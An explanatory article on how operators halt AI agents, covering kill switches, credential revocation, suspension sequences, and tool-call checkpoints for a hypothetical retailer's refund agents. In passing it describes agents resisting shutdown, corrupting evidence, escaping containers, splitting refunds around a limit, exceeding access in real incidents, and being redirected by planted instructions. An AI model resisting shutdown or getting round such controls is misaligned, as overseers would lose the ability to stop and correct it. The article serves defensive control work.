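# Emergency stops and graded intervention for autonomous AI agents

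## What it means to stop an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. For example, an agent with access to the right account can cancel a hotel booking, rather than just explain how to do it as a chatbot would. An emergency stop is any measure people use to halt an agent, or some part of what it does, because something has gone wrong. These measures range from holding back a single payment to switching off every agent a company runs.

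Lawmakers and software vendors often speak of a "kill switch", and the EU's AI Act requires a "stop" button or something similar for high-risk systems. The idea comes from machinery and only partly fits agents. A lathe stands in one place and has one power supply, whereas an agent consists of several pieces of software on several computers, which often belong to different companies. Halting one piece can leave the others running.

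### The parts of a running agent

The model is the part of an agent that most people think of as AI. In most current agents it is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The agent program is conventional software that calls the model in a loop. It sends the model the task and a record of what has happened so far. If the model's reply contains a request to act, the program carries it out, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model.

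Each such request is a tool call, and the tools are whatever the program can reach, such as an email account, a database, a web browser or a payment service. To use them, the program needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that those services accept as proof of permission. An agent may also start sub-agents for smaller tasks, and these can keep working after the original agent has halted. Engineers often call the agent program a harness. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* uses that word for the software that connects a model to files, accounts and tools.

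The division between model and program matters a great deal for stopping an agent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, points out that a model asked to send an email "emits a request and nothing more". Suppose a customer writes that a parcel never arrived. The model produces a short piece of structured text naming the refund tool, the order number and an amount, but this doesn't move any money. The agent program reads the text, checks whether this agent may refund that amount (if the program includes such a check), attaches the payment credential and sends the request to the payment service. The customer gets the money only if the payment service accepts the request.

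After the model produces its output, conventional software carries out every further step and can block any of them. As Perez argues, revoking a credential, closing an account or severing a connection will therefore stop the program whatever the model produces. Even text in which a model resists its own shutdown has no effect until a program executes it.

The argument depends on the agent being unable to interfere with the controls that stop it. An agent that can edit files on the server where its program runs may be able to change the program, or copy a credential and use it from elsewhere. Perez therefore wants stops to rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. They belong in the control plane, the management software that starts, limits and stops agents, which the operator keeps out of their reach.

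Perez counts six places where someone can halt an agent, but a halt at any one of them leaves some of the agent's activity able to continue. If the model's provider stops it from generating, tool calls already issued may still go through. If the company using the agent cuts off one tool, the agent program may retry, choose another tool or take another route. Shutting down the server that runs the agent program stops it only until it starts again on a different server. Shutting down the servers that run the model leaves the agent program running with its tool calls pending.

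The processors and the electricity supply are further down. Export controls limit who may acquire processors but do not control what the owners run on them, and a power cut can corrupt logs that investigators need. A company that rents its model cannot control the provider's processors or power, so in practice it has to stop an agent through its own program, tools and credentials. In a footnote, Perez adds a seventh place to the list, the channel that a group of agents use to communicate.

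Stopping an agent at any of these places does not undo what it has already done. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still open to recall. The article also reports August 2026 advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that stopping the agents' own processes may not be enough, and that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

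### Emergency stops on machines

Machine builders treat how a person triggers an emergency stop separately from how the machine then comes to rest. ISO 13850, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), covers the triggering. A single human action must be enough. The stop must work at all times and override the machine's other functions without impairing other protective measures. IDEC, a maker of industrial switches, gives examples of such measures, including functions that free a trapped person or put out a fire. The machine then stays at rest until an operator deliberately resets it. An earlier edition, ISO (2006), said an emergency stop should prevent damage to "work in progress" as well as harm to people and the machine.

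Most of ISO 13850's requirements for emergency stops apply readily to AI agents. A message telling the model to stop does not qualify as an emergency stop, because the model's reply is only more output and overrides nothing. A procedure that needs two managers and a support ticket does not qualify either, because an emergency stop must take a single human action. Hosting software that automatically restarts crashed programs would undo a stop within seconds unless the operator also disabled the restart. Logs and fraud checks must keep running after the agent stops.

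Leuze, which makes safety sensors, says machine builders rank emergency stops below guards and safe design as protective measures because an emergency stop works only if a person triggers it. For agents, the equivalent of guards and safe design is to limit their powers in advance. A firm that never lets an agent change a supplier's bank details needs no emergency stop for that action. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint publication of several national agencies, goes further and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

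IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power. As Schneider Electric summarises them, a category 0 stop is uncontrolled because it immediately removes power from the actuators (the motors and drives that move the machine). A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine slows under control, then removes it once the machine stands still. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the drives keep their power afterwards, as Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains for robot arms.

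A category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, is sometimes dangerous. Leuze notes that a vertical axis without a brake can drop once the power is off. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a workplace where the emergency stop leaves a two-legged robot's power on, because a walking robot that loses power falls over. The system instead commands the robot to halt and stay standing while keeping its balance. The paper tentatively classes this as closest to category 1, since it leaves open whether and when the power goes off.

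Neither standard covers AI agents, so they apply to agents only by analogy. The analogy works best if power at the actuators corresponds to an agent's ability to make tool calls. An operator controls that ability much more directly through credentials and network access than through electricity.

A category 0 stop for an agent immediately revokes its credentials and kills its program, even in the middle of a task. If this happens after the payment service has sent a refund but before the program has recorded it, the next agent to open the case finds no refund on file and pays again.

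A category 1 stop blocks new tasks, lets the current tool call finish or cancels it, records the state of the work, and only then revokes the agent's credentials and ends the program. The drawback is a delay during which a faulty agent keeps its permissions.

A category 2 stop pauses the agent but leaves its credentials valid and its program loaded, so that it can resume immediately. This suits an agent waiting for a person to approve a purchase. It is a poor choice for an agent under suspicion, because a thief who has copied the credential, or a sub-agent that shares it, can keep using it while the agent is paused. Machine builders follow a similar rule. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, category 2 is for changing operating modes, and operators may not use it to shut a machine down when there is danger. A firm can also pause an agent without using category 2, by saving the agent's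 state for later and revoking its credentials.

### Four kinds of stopping problem

A clean way to stop a system is of little use if nobody notices the danger, or if the person who notices has no power to act. Perez therefore compares escalators, process plants, railways and agentic AI by asking what people can halt in each, who may halt it, what evidence justifies a halt, and whose knowledge counts.

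Escalators are the simple case because anyone nearby can see the hazard, anyone may press the stop button, and pressing it generally makes riders safer. Even so, people sometimes fail to press it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. A needless stop can also do harm, because an emergency stop takes effect immediately and can itself injure riders. Routine halts therefore use a slower "glide stop". Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its buttons for fear of pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

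A process plant, such as a refinery or a reactor, holds material that is hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction, and an abrupt halt can cause the release that operators want to prevent. They therefore shut the plant down in a fixed sequence, with automatic valves that act when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The hazard is also harder to see than a man on an escalator, since staff know it only through instruments. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, the control room attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar condensate problem, and a release of toxic gas killed four workers. Perez sees the same need for sequence in AI agents, because a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent, and a clean stop has to close each of them in turn.

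Stopping a train changes what the trains behind it can safely do. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, the guard of a stalled train had to go back at least three-quarters of a mile and place small explosive charges on the rail, which went off under the wheels of the next train to warn its driver. On current trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes only at a platform, while between stations it alerts the driver, who decides where to stop.

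That arrangement is sensible, but it depends on people getting a response. In 2013, smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park. Passengers pulled the alarm, and when they saw no response, about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers that it had been received.

According to Perez, agentic AI combines these difficulties. A stop may have to follow a sequence and reach several systems at once, and the people who carry it out must be able to tell a genuine order from a false one. The model's developer, the company using the agent and the server operator can each halt only part of it, and knowledge of the danger is divided among them in the same way. Perez adds that a capable agent, unlike an escalator, plant or train, may act against the stop or corrupt the evidence for it.

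Scattered control and resistance are separate problems, though. Plenty of networked software already runs across several companies, so only resistance is new. An agent with an ordinary software fault poses only the problem of scattered control, so the process plant and the railway are good guides to what stopping it requires.

### One faulty agent among two hundred

A hypothetical online retailer shows how these difficulties can occur together. It runs 200 AI agents for customer service, all using the same agent program and the same model, which it rents from a provider. Each agent can read orders, write to customers and request refunds through a payment service. Then one of the agents starts issuing refunds nobody asked for.

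Nobody knows why yet. The agent's memory may contain a corrupted record, or a customer's message may have contained hidden instructions. The program that all 200 agents share may also have a fault that has appeared in only one of them so far.

Something close to this may already have happened. *How to tackle agentic drift and build trust at scale* (Amla, 2026) mentions a customer-service agent that began approving refunds against company policy. The anecdote is second-hand, though, and Amla is an executive at Kyndryl, an IT services firm with a consulting business.

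Anyone who checks the retailer's accounts can see the wrong payments. But killing the agent in the middle of a refund may leave a payment unrecorded, and its waiting customers will pass to the other 199 agents, which may have the same fault.

The retailer has to choose both the scope and the strength of an intervention. Scope is how much the intervention covers: one request, one agent, one decision class (a defined type of action, such as refunds above a set amount, across all agents) or every agent. Strength is how severely it limits the work, from slowing it through restricting and pausing it to terminating it. The term "kill switch" tends to obscure this difference because it suggests the greatest strength without specifying the scope. The table shows how scope and strength combine in the refund case, where the decision class is refunds above $100.

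| Scope | Slow | Restrict | Pause | Terminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request | Delay the refund by ten minutes | Cap the refund at the price of the order | Hold the refund until an employee approves it | Reject the refund for good |
| One agent | Allow the agent five refunds an hour | Revoke its payment credential and let it go on answering customers | Suspend it and save its state | End its run and block any restart |
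| One decision class | Delay every refund above $100 by an hour | Allow refunds above $100 only to the card that paid | Hold all refunds above $100 in a queue | Permanently remove the power to refund more than $100 from all agents |
| Every agent | Limit the rate of tool calls for all 200 | Let all 200 read records and change nothing | Suspend all 200 and save their state | Shut down all 200 for good and revoke their credentials |

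An intervention that affects many agents can be milder than one that affects a single agent. Delaying every large refund by an hour barely disturbs customers, and it protects the retailer if the fault is in the shared program. But it doesn't affect small refunds, and it helps only if someone uses the hour to check the payments. Terminating the one agent is permanent, does nothing about the other 199, and may destroy the record in the agent's memory that would have explained the fault.

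Vendors already sell controls for several of these cells. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes a product from the security company Straiker that can suspend an individual agent, revoke its access to tools and data, or take it offline. These are three strengths of intervention at the same scope. CrowdStrike's own product stops an agent, bars it from the company network and prevents it from restarting on a chosen computer or group of computers. Its scope therefore depends on which computers are chosen, and an agent that can run elsewhere needs a wider block.

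JetStream Security promises the narrowest stop, a reversible one that halts a single agent while the others keep working, according to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026). These are the vendors' own descriptions, but JetStream's shows what a narrow stop requires. Each agent gets its authority from its own entitlements, so the operator can withdraw one agent's access without affecting the others'. If the retailer's 200 agents all pay refunds with one shared key, revoking the key stops refunds everywhere. To stop only the faulty agent from paying, the retailer would have to block that agent's requests inside the agent program or halt the agent altogether.

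## Suspending a single agent

If the retailer believes that only one of its 200 agents is faulty, it can suspend that agent, which means halting it but keeping its state so that it can resume later. The employee who orders this should need to press only one button. The control plane then has to carry out a sequence of steps, because the agent's program, model, credentials and unfinished requests are in different places.

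The order of the steps matters because some steps make others impossible. The retailer can cancel pending refunds only while it is connected to the payment service, so it should cancel them before cutting the connection. The order below suits an agent with an ordinary fault. If an attacker may be controlling the agent, the retailer should revoke the agent's credentials first and accept that some work will stay half done.

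### The suspension sequence

Staff first have to find the agent and its owner. The retailer's accounts team sees only wrong refunds in a ledger, so it must trace a refund to the agent that requested it, the computer that agent runs on, the credentials it holds and the employee responsible for it. A registry of agents records these links. Without one, staff may halt an agent that is working correctly, or spend an afternoon searching while the faulty one keeps requesting wrong refunds.

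Few companies seem to have such a registry. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the vendor Strata, 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their agents, and 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or system in all their environments. In May 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to establish who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it before they deploy it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

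Blocking new calls to the model prevents the agent from choosing further actions. The operator can do this at the gateway that forwards requests to the model's provider, or by revoking the agent program's API key for the model. If the operator blocks only an agent's refund tool, for example, the program passes the error back to the model, and the model's next output may request store credit instead. Some agent programs switch to a second provider when the first doesn't respond, so the block has to cover every model the program can reach.

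Tool calls that the model requested before the suspension can still go through, so an agent program with twelve refunds in its queue may send them all. The control plane should delete unsent refunds from the queue and request cancellation of any that the payment service has received but not paid. Refunds that have gone through need a compensating action later.

The agent program is still running at this point, and it can do damage without a model. For example, the agent may have already written a script that changes customer records every ten minutes. An operating system can freeze a running program, which keeps the contents of its memory, or end it, which erases anything the program had not saved. Suspending an agent requires freezing the agent program and everything it has started, including the script. A frozen program resumes where it left off, so staff also need to clear any retries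 it had planned before they let it continue.

Revoking the agent's credentials stops others from using them, such as a thief or a program on another computer. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* lists what the NCSC's August 2026 advice counts as credentials, including API keys (which programs use much as people use passwords), OAuth grants (a user's permission for one program to act in another), SSH keys (for logging in to remote computers), and sessions that are already open.

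Open sessions are easy to miss when suspending an agent, which may be able to continue working in one after its credentials are revoked. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) covers a survey of IT and security leaders by Delinea, a vendor of identity-security software. Some organisations could revoke an agent's credentials immediately but needed more time to end its session. Of the leaders surveyed, 42% had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when its session ended.

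Cutting the agent's network access stops it from using credentials that nobody has listed, such as those for a shared spreadsheet that an employee connected months ago without telling the IT department. Turner reports that the NCSC advises organisations to deny network connections by default where possible and permit only the ones an agent needs. Following this advice makes the cut simpler because the operator has few permitted connections to remove. The agent could still delete files on its own computer, so the operator also has to freeze the program.

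Suspending an agent doesn't necessarily stop its sub-agents and scheduled tasks, which may run elsewhere with their own credentials. If the faulty agent has passed fifty cases to five sub-agents, they will keep applying the same wrong refund rule after it is suspended, and a task it scheduled for midnight will still run. The control plane can find these sub-agents and tasks only if it recorded which agent started each one.

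Such arrangements are common, according to Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), which reports an October 2026 survey of 900 senior technology leaders in the US and UK. Gravitee sells software for managing agents, so it benefits from finding gaps. Of the respondents, 97% ran agents that call other agents, and 40% connected theirs to other organisations' agents. The retailer cannot freeze another company's agent, so it can only refuse that agent's requests and ask the company to stop it.

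The operator also has to prevent hosting software, or an employee who assumes the program has crashed, from restarting the agent. The control plane should therefore mark the agent as suspended and refuse credentials to any new copy.

Even a deliberate restart can bring the fault back. OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant agent, keeps a long-term memory, and malicious instructions that an attacker plants there can survive restarts. In its case study *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority warns of this risk and advises owners to rebuild a compromised agent from a clean copy rather than restart it.

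Rebuilding destroys evidence, so staff need to save the logs and the agent's state first. By default, OpenClaw writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart, so an owner who reboots the machine to stop the agent also erases the record of what it did. IMDA advises sending the logs to a permanent folder instead. The NCSC wants organisations to keep transcripts of the agent's activity, access logs and records of network traffic, where possible in a form that nobody can alter.

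Saving the logs is the last step, but logging has to be running before anything goes wrong. In Gravitee's survey, only one in eight respondents could fully reconstruct what an agent had done 30 days earlier.

### Keeping the controls out of the agent's reach

OpenClaw also shows why these steps should not run on the agent's own computer under the agent's own account. By default, OpenClaw has all the permissions of the user who installed it. Unless the user turns on sandboxing, which confines the program to a restricted environment, it can read any file the user can, including the keys, tokens and session data it stores.

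An agent can edit or delete a stop script stored in its own account. Even an agent that isn't resisting shutdown may delete the script if someone asks it to free up disk space and the file looks unused.

IMDA therefore advises organisations to enforce kill switches, logging and outbound-connection limits from a separate control plane that the agent can neither access nor modify. IMDA says an agent that can disable any of these "is not contained". The retailer could run its agents on one set of computers and its stop controls on another, with administrator credentials that no agent holds. IMDA warns that ordinary software containers may not isolate an agent well enough, because they share parts of the host computer's operating system and a program can escape from them.

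Advice published by the NCSC on 20 August 2026 extends this separation to the model. It recommends that organisations separate the running of agents, the supporting infrastructure and the services that run the models where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The agency issued the advice after several incidents in which AI models and agents took unsanctioned actions, and plans to replace it with formal guidance.

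The NCSC wants operators to be able to "pull the plug" on agents immediately, Turner reports. That may mean cutting both the agents' network access and their links to the infrastructure that runs their models.

Each of these cuts stops something that the other does not. If the operator cuts only the link to the model, the agent program can still send the refunds in its queue. If the operator cuts only the outside network, an agent whose model runs on the company's own computers can still choose actions and carry them out on internal databases.

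The strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction allows no external network access and uses a locally hosted model. This greatly limits what an agent can reach, but it also means that the operator cannot stop the agent by disconnecting it from the internet and has to break the internal link between agent and model instead.

Operators should test these controls rather than assume they work. The NCSC warns that agents could find and exploit weaknesses in them, and it recommends several layers of isolation with regular checks. IMDA adds that a network restriction can appear in the settings but have no effect because of how the underlying system is configured. It advises organisations to attempt forbidden actions and see whether the controls block them. The retailer could test its stop in the same way, by suspending a healthy agent on a quiet morning and checking whether the payment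 service still receives requests from it.

### How long a revocation takes

A revocation may take effect long after the operator orders it. Many services admit an agent that presents an access token, a credential with an expiry time that a separate sign-in service issues. The receiving service often checks only that the token is genuine and has not expired. This check is fast because it does not involve contacting the sign-in service, but it also does not detect that the operator has revoked the agent's access, so the token may keep working until it expires.

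Suppose a token is valid for 60 minutes, and the retailer revokes the agent's access just after issuing one. If the agent makes two calls a second, it can make 7,200 more calls before the token expires. If the retailer instead revokes access at a random moment in the token's life, an average of 30 minutes remains, enough for 3,600 calls.

Operators can shorten this delay by issuing tokens that expire sooner, or by making each service recheck tokens with the sign-in service while they are in use. The table compares these methods for the retailer, assuming each of its 200 agents makes two calls a second to a single service.

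| Method | Most calls one agent can make after revocation | Requests to the sign-in service per hour, all 200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, no recheck | 7,200 | 200 |
| 5-minute token, no recheck | 600 | 2,400 |
| Recheck every 30 seconds | 60 | 24,000 |
| Recheck at every call | None, apart from calls already accepted | 1,440,000 |

These limits hold only if the sign-in service stops issuing new tokens to the suspended agent. Agent programs often have a second, longer-lived credential for renewing their tokens. If the operator forgets to revoke it, five-minute tokens offer little protection, because the program gets a new one every five minutes.

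Short-lived tokens work with services that cannot recheck whether a token is still valid. They also limit the damage from an unnoticed theft, because the copied token soon expires. Rechecking helps only after somebody decides to revoke the agent's access, but it can then end that access almost immediately.

Rechecking every call takes 600 times as many requests as using five-minute tokens, adds a small delay to each call, and makes the payment service dependent on the sign-in service. If the sign-in service breaks down, the payment service must either turn away all 200 agents or accept tokens it cannot check. The retailer could reasonably recheck every refund, where a wrong call costs money, and rely on five-minute tokens for order lookups.

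Another method avoids much of the delay by never giving the agent the real credential. IMDA describes a setup in which the agent sends its requests with a placeholder, and a proxy between the agent and outside services replaces the placeholder with a real credential from a secure store. The NCSC also suggests using proxies this way. If an operator blocks the agent at the proxy, its next request fails, even if the real credential is still valid. This works only if the agent has no other route to the service, which is another reason to deny network connections by default.

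Many companies use much cruder credentials. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey with Strata, 44% used or planned to use static API keys for their agents, and 43% usernames and passwords. A static key does not expire quickly, so one that the operator overlooks may keep working for months.

In Gravitee's survey, only 6% of respondents could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour, although 58% had already had to revoke an agent's access during a live incident. So at least 52% had been through such an incident and still could not revoke access within an hour. These answers were self-reported, and timed drills might give a different figure. If an agent makes two calls a second, each hour of delay allows another 7,200 calls.

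### Why each agent needs its own identity

Revoking a credential that all 200 agents share stops all of them. The payment service cannot identify the faulty agent, because its logs record every refund under one name. The retailer can freeze that agent's program, but if the agent has copied the shared credential to another computer, the retailer must also revoke the credential for all 200 agents.

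Agents that use an employee's account cause a similar problem. According to Help Net Security, an agent can inherit the permissions of the person who launches it, which may include privileges accumulated over years. Revoking the account's access locks out both the employee and the agent, and investigators may struggle to tell whether the employee or the agent deleted a file.

Both IMDA and the NCSC advise organisations to give agents their own identities, but only 17% of Gravitee's respondents did so for every agent. Responsibility is also often unclear. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 15% of organisations said that more than three-quarters of their agents had defined owners.

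In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose identifiers that would also work between companies, partly because it may be unclear whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. They would give an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, and make information about that instance available to anyone who deals with it. They compare this to an aircraft ID, which identifies a particular Boeing 747 and can also lead to information about other 747s.

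Suppose one of the retailer's suppliers receives a string of absurd orders. With the agent's ID, the supplier could find the retailer's emergency contact and say which agent sent the orders. If the fault turned out to be in the agent program, the retailer could use the same records to find every other agent running it.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) includes IDs in a larger set of proposals for technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents. Some would attribute actions to particular agents and their users, while others would shape how agents interact or help people detect and remedy harm. One proposal, identity binding, ties an agent to the legal identity of a person or company, so that someone is answerable for it.

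An ID can help stop an agent only if services refuse requests that lack a valid one. It also has to be hard to copy, because a faulty agent that uses another's ID could get the wrong agent suspended. Turner reports that the NCSC encourages organisations to start modestly, by using internet addresses that outsiders can trace back to them and adding identifying information to their agents' outgoing messages. These steps would help outsiders report a problem but would not let them stop the agent.

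Sub-agents also need their own IDs, linked to the agent that started them, so that the operator can suspend either one sub-agent or the whole group. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists traceable identity and interruptibility among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It adds that some of the principles are much easier to put into practice than others, and that multi-agent systems in particular remain an area of research.

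Separate identities help most when each agent has a narrow job. IMDA recommends several agents with clearly defined roles, such as one for scheduling and another for coding, over a single agent with unrestricted access. An operator can then suspend the scheduling agent without interrupting the coding work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies also advise against ever giving agents broad or unrestricted access.

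Companies may overestimate how well they follow this advice. In a survey by Cequence, a security vendor, 94% of enterprises trusted that their agents did not have excessive permissions, but only 33% enforced this.

### What vendors claim to stop

Companies are experimenting with layers of tools that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they need, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI overhauled its response procedures after its agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

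Most commercial products act at one point in the sequence, and knowing which point makes their vendors' claims easier to judge. If CrowdStrike's product works as the company claims, it can stop the program, cut network access and prevent a relaunch, but only on computers that CrowdStrike's software can control.

Microsoft says its Entra Agent ID gives agents identities in the same directory companies use for their employees' accounts, so that administrators can control agents' access there. Such a directory is a natural place to revoke one agent's access. But disabling the agent's identity there would not cancel a static key that the agent holds for an outside payment service.

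MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that sells software for connecting business systems, describes its Agent Fabric product as a registry of a company's agents combined with a gateway that applies rules to their traffic. A gateway can block an agent's next request immediately, but only if the request passes through it.

A buyer can check claims like these with a test agent that has an open session, a queued refund and a running sub-agent. After pressing the button, the buyer should check the payment service's own records for further activity, because the vendor's dashboard may show only the parts of the agent that the product controls.

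## Halting one type of decision across many agents

Suppose the retailer suspends its faulty agent, and an hour later two other agents start issuing refunds nobody asked for. The fault now probably lies in something all 200 agents share, such as the agent program or the model. Suspending all of them would stop the wrong refunds, but customers asking where their parcels are would get no answer. The retailer can instead halt one decision class, refunds above $100, and let the agents continue their other work.

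Revoking the agents' payment credentials would block too many refunds, because the same credential usually covers both small and large ones. The retailer needs a control that checks the contents of each request.

### The tool-call checkpoint

A tool-call checkpoint is conventional software between the agents and their tools. It checks each call against a set of rules, then forwards it to the tool, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve. If 200 agents' calls all pass through checkpoints that use the same rule set, one new rule applies to every agent from its next call, and nobody has to work out first which agents are faulty.

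Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, proposed a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the conditions that must hold) and an enforcement (what the software then does). The retailer's rule could follow the same pattern:

```
rule halt_large_refunds          (applies to all agents)
  trigger:  an agent calls the refund tool
  check:    amount > $100
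  enforce:  hold the call in the staff queue
            return "refund held for review" to the agent program
```

Agent 31 requests a $40 refund for a late parcel. The call uses the refund tool, so the checkpoint compares the amount with the $100 limit. The amount is below the limit and no other rule applies, so the checkpoint forwards the call and the payment service pays the customer.

Agent 87 then requests a $240 refund for a broken lamp. This amount is above the limit, so the checkpoint puts the call in the staff queue instead of sending it to the payment service. The agent program passes the "held for review" message to the model, which can tell the customer that the refund is waiting. Agent 87 moves on to a question about delivery times.

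The message helps because a blocked agent may otherwise keep trying, though even a clear reason doesn't always prevent this. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) gave their agent a structured reason for every refusal, but on one task it still ran into the same refusal repeatedly and failed all five attempts.

Models often break their instructions, so adding a sentence to every agent's instructions may not stop a type of decision, though it would be simpler than building a checkpoint. In *NOMOS*, a preprint from the company Corners, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a fairly small open model on airline tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Although the model's instructions included the airline's policy, 66.3% of its calls that changed a record violated the policy clauses the researchers checked. Such violations are also easy to overlook. When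 Reddy and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini on the same airline tasks, 78% of the failures left a wrong entry in the database without any tool reporting an error.

An emergency rule also has to take priority over the rules already in force. The retailer may have an older rule that allows refunds up to $500 for long-standing customers, and a checkpoint that stops at the first matching rule could apply that rule and never reach the halt. *Agentao* (2026) describes an agent program that checks some denials before its ordinary rules, so that a broad permission cannot override them. The retailer's halt should be one of the denials checked first.

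### Choosing what counts as the same decision

The retailer chose to halt refunds above $100, but it could draw the boundary in other ways. Each of them leaves something out.

| Class defined by | Example of a rule | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Block every call to the refund tool | Store credit and free replacements, which cost the retailer money through other tools |
| Parameter | Hold refunds above $100, or to a card that did not pay for the order | A $240 refund split into three of $80 |
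| Consequence | Hold any call that will cost the retailer more than $100 | Costs that nobody can work out from the call, such as a promise made in an email |
| Reversibility | Hold any call that staff could not undo the next day | Thousands of small mistakes that staff could undo one by one but not all together |
| Data touched | Hold any call that uses customers' bank details | Wrong refunds that use only an order number |

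A rule based on the tool is the quickest to write and check, because every call includes the tool's name, but it also blocks the most legitimate work. When Wang and colleagues asked a model to write safety rules for a household robot, one of the rules banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water a plant. The researchers' own rule depended on what the liquid would land on.

Rules based on parameters are narrower. Yu and colleagues used a rule that let a simulated banking agent pay only recipients whom the user had named or paid before. This rule and two others stopped every attempt to send money to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 test runs, the agent diverted a payment to someone the user had paid before, which the rule allowed.

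The retailer cares most about consequences, but they are hard to turn into a rule. Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that a program can decide from the call and the current state of the system, which excludes anything that needs legal interpretation or human judgement. Such a program can still take a lot into account. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the airline rules use the cancellation reason a customer gives in conversation, and the retail rules track the state of each order.

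A checkpoint can also use a model where judgement is needed. In *ActGov* (2026), the model only labels the context, for example by classifying where a parameter came from, and fixed rules make the decision. This makes it harder for instructions hidden in a document to get a call approved, although a wrong label can still lead to a wrong decision. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) lists fallible judgements and irreversible effects among the reasons the classical theory of program monitoring does not apply directly to agents.

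A rule based on reversibility suits emergencies well because it holds only the actions that staff could not undo later. But whether an action can be undone changes with time. Staff can reverse an order's cancellation until the warehouse sells the item to someone else, so the checkpoint has to look up the state of the order at the time of the call.

### Harm built from permitted steps

None of these definitions helps much if the checkpoint considers each call separately. After the $240 refund fails, the model may well request three refunds of $80, without any intention of evading the rule, because that is a plausible next step for a system trained to complete its task. To catch this, the check needs a memory:

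```
  check:    amount + refunds already paid or requested
            on this order > $100
```

All the checkpoints have to share that memory, or three agents could each refund $80 on the same order. They also have to record each refund before forwarding it, or two calls that arrive at almost the same moment could both pass because neither would be in the total yet. The rule still misses a customer who gets $80 back on each of ten orders, unless the retailer also keeps a total per customer.

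Rules about data also need a record of the agent's earlier actions. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule that forbids uploading a file if an agent copied it from a protected one and has not rewritten it since. The rule is precise when the agent copies and writes files through separate, clearly named tools. If the agent uses one general tool that runs any command, the monitor receives each action as a string of text, and the rule can only approximate its intent. An operator who expects to halt particular actions should therefore give agents narrow tools, such as one for refunds and another for store credit.

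A checkpoint checks only the actions that pass through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) confirmed this by comparing the records of several controls with activity observed at the operating-system level. A halt on refunds therefore works best if the agents hold only placeholder credentials, so that a request that bypasses the checkpoint cannot issue a refund.

### How well rules work in tests

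Wang and colleagues first tested AgentSpec on an agent that writes and runs code. They gave it risky instructions in 25 categories and wrote a rule for each category. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79%. In two categories, the agent's code turned out not to contain the fault. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

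The table shows their results for a household robot alongside results from newer tests. Yu and colleagues' system, NOMOS, uses a model to turn a written policy into rules in advance, then enforces the rules without a model. Yu and colleagues also reran Progent, an earlier system in which a model writes new rules for each task. The banking tests come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the material an agent reads.

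| Test | Unsafe actions, without → with rules | Tasks completed, without → with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, household robot | Up to 79% of hazardous tasks, depending on the hazard → 0% | 58.6% → 54.3% of safe tasks |
| Reddy and colleagues, airline | Not measured as a rate | 29.6% → 42.0% |
| Yu and colleagues, airline | 66.3% → 2.6% of record changes | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues, retail | 30.8% → 6.9% of record changes | 52.4% → 50.2% |
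| Yu and colleagues, banking | 46.5% → 0% of attacks succeeded | 79.2% → 70.8% when not under attack |
| Progent, rerun by Yu and colleagues, banking | 46.5% → 5.6% of attacks succeeded | 79.2% → 62.5% when not under attack |

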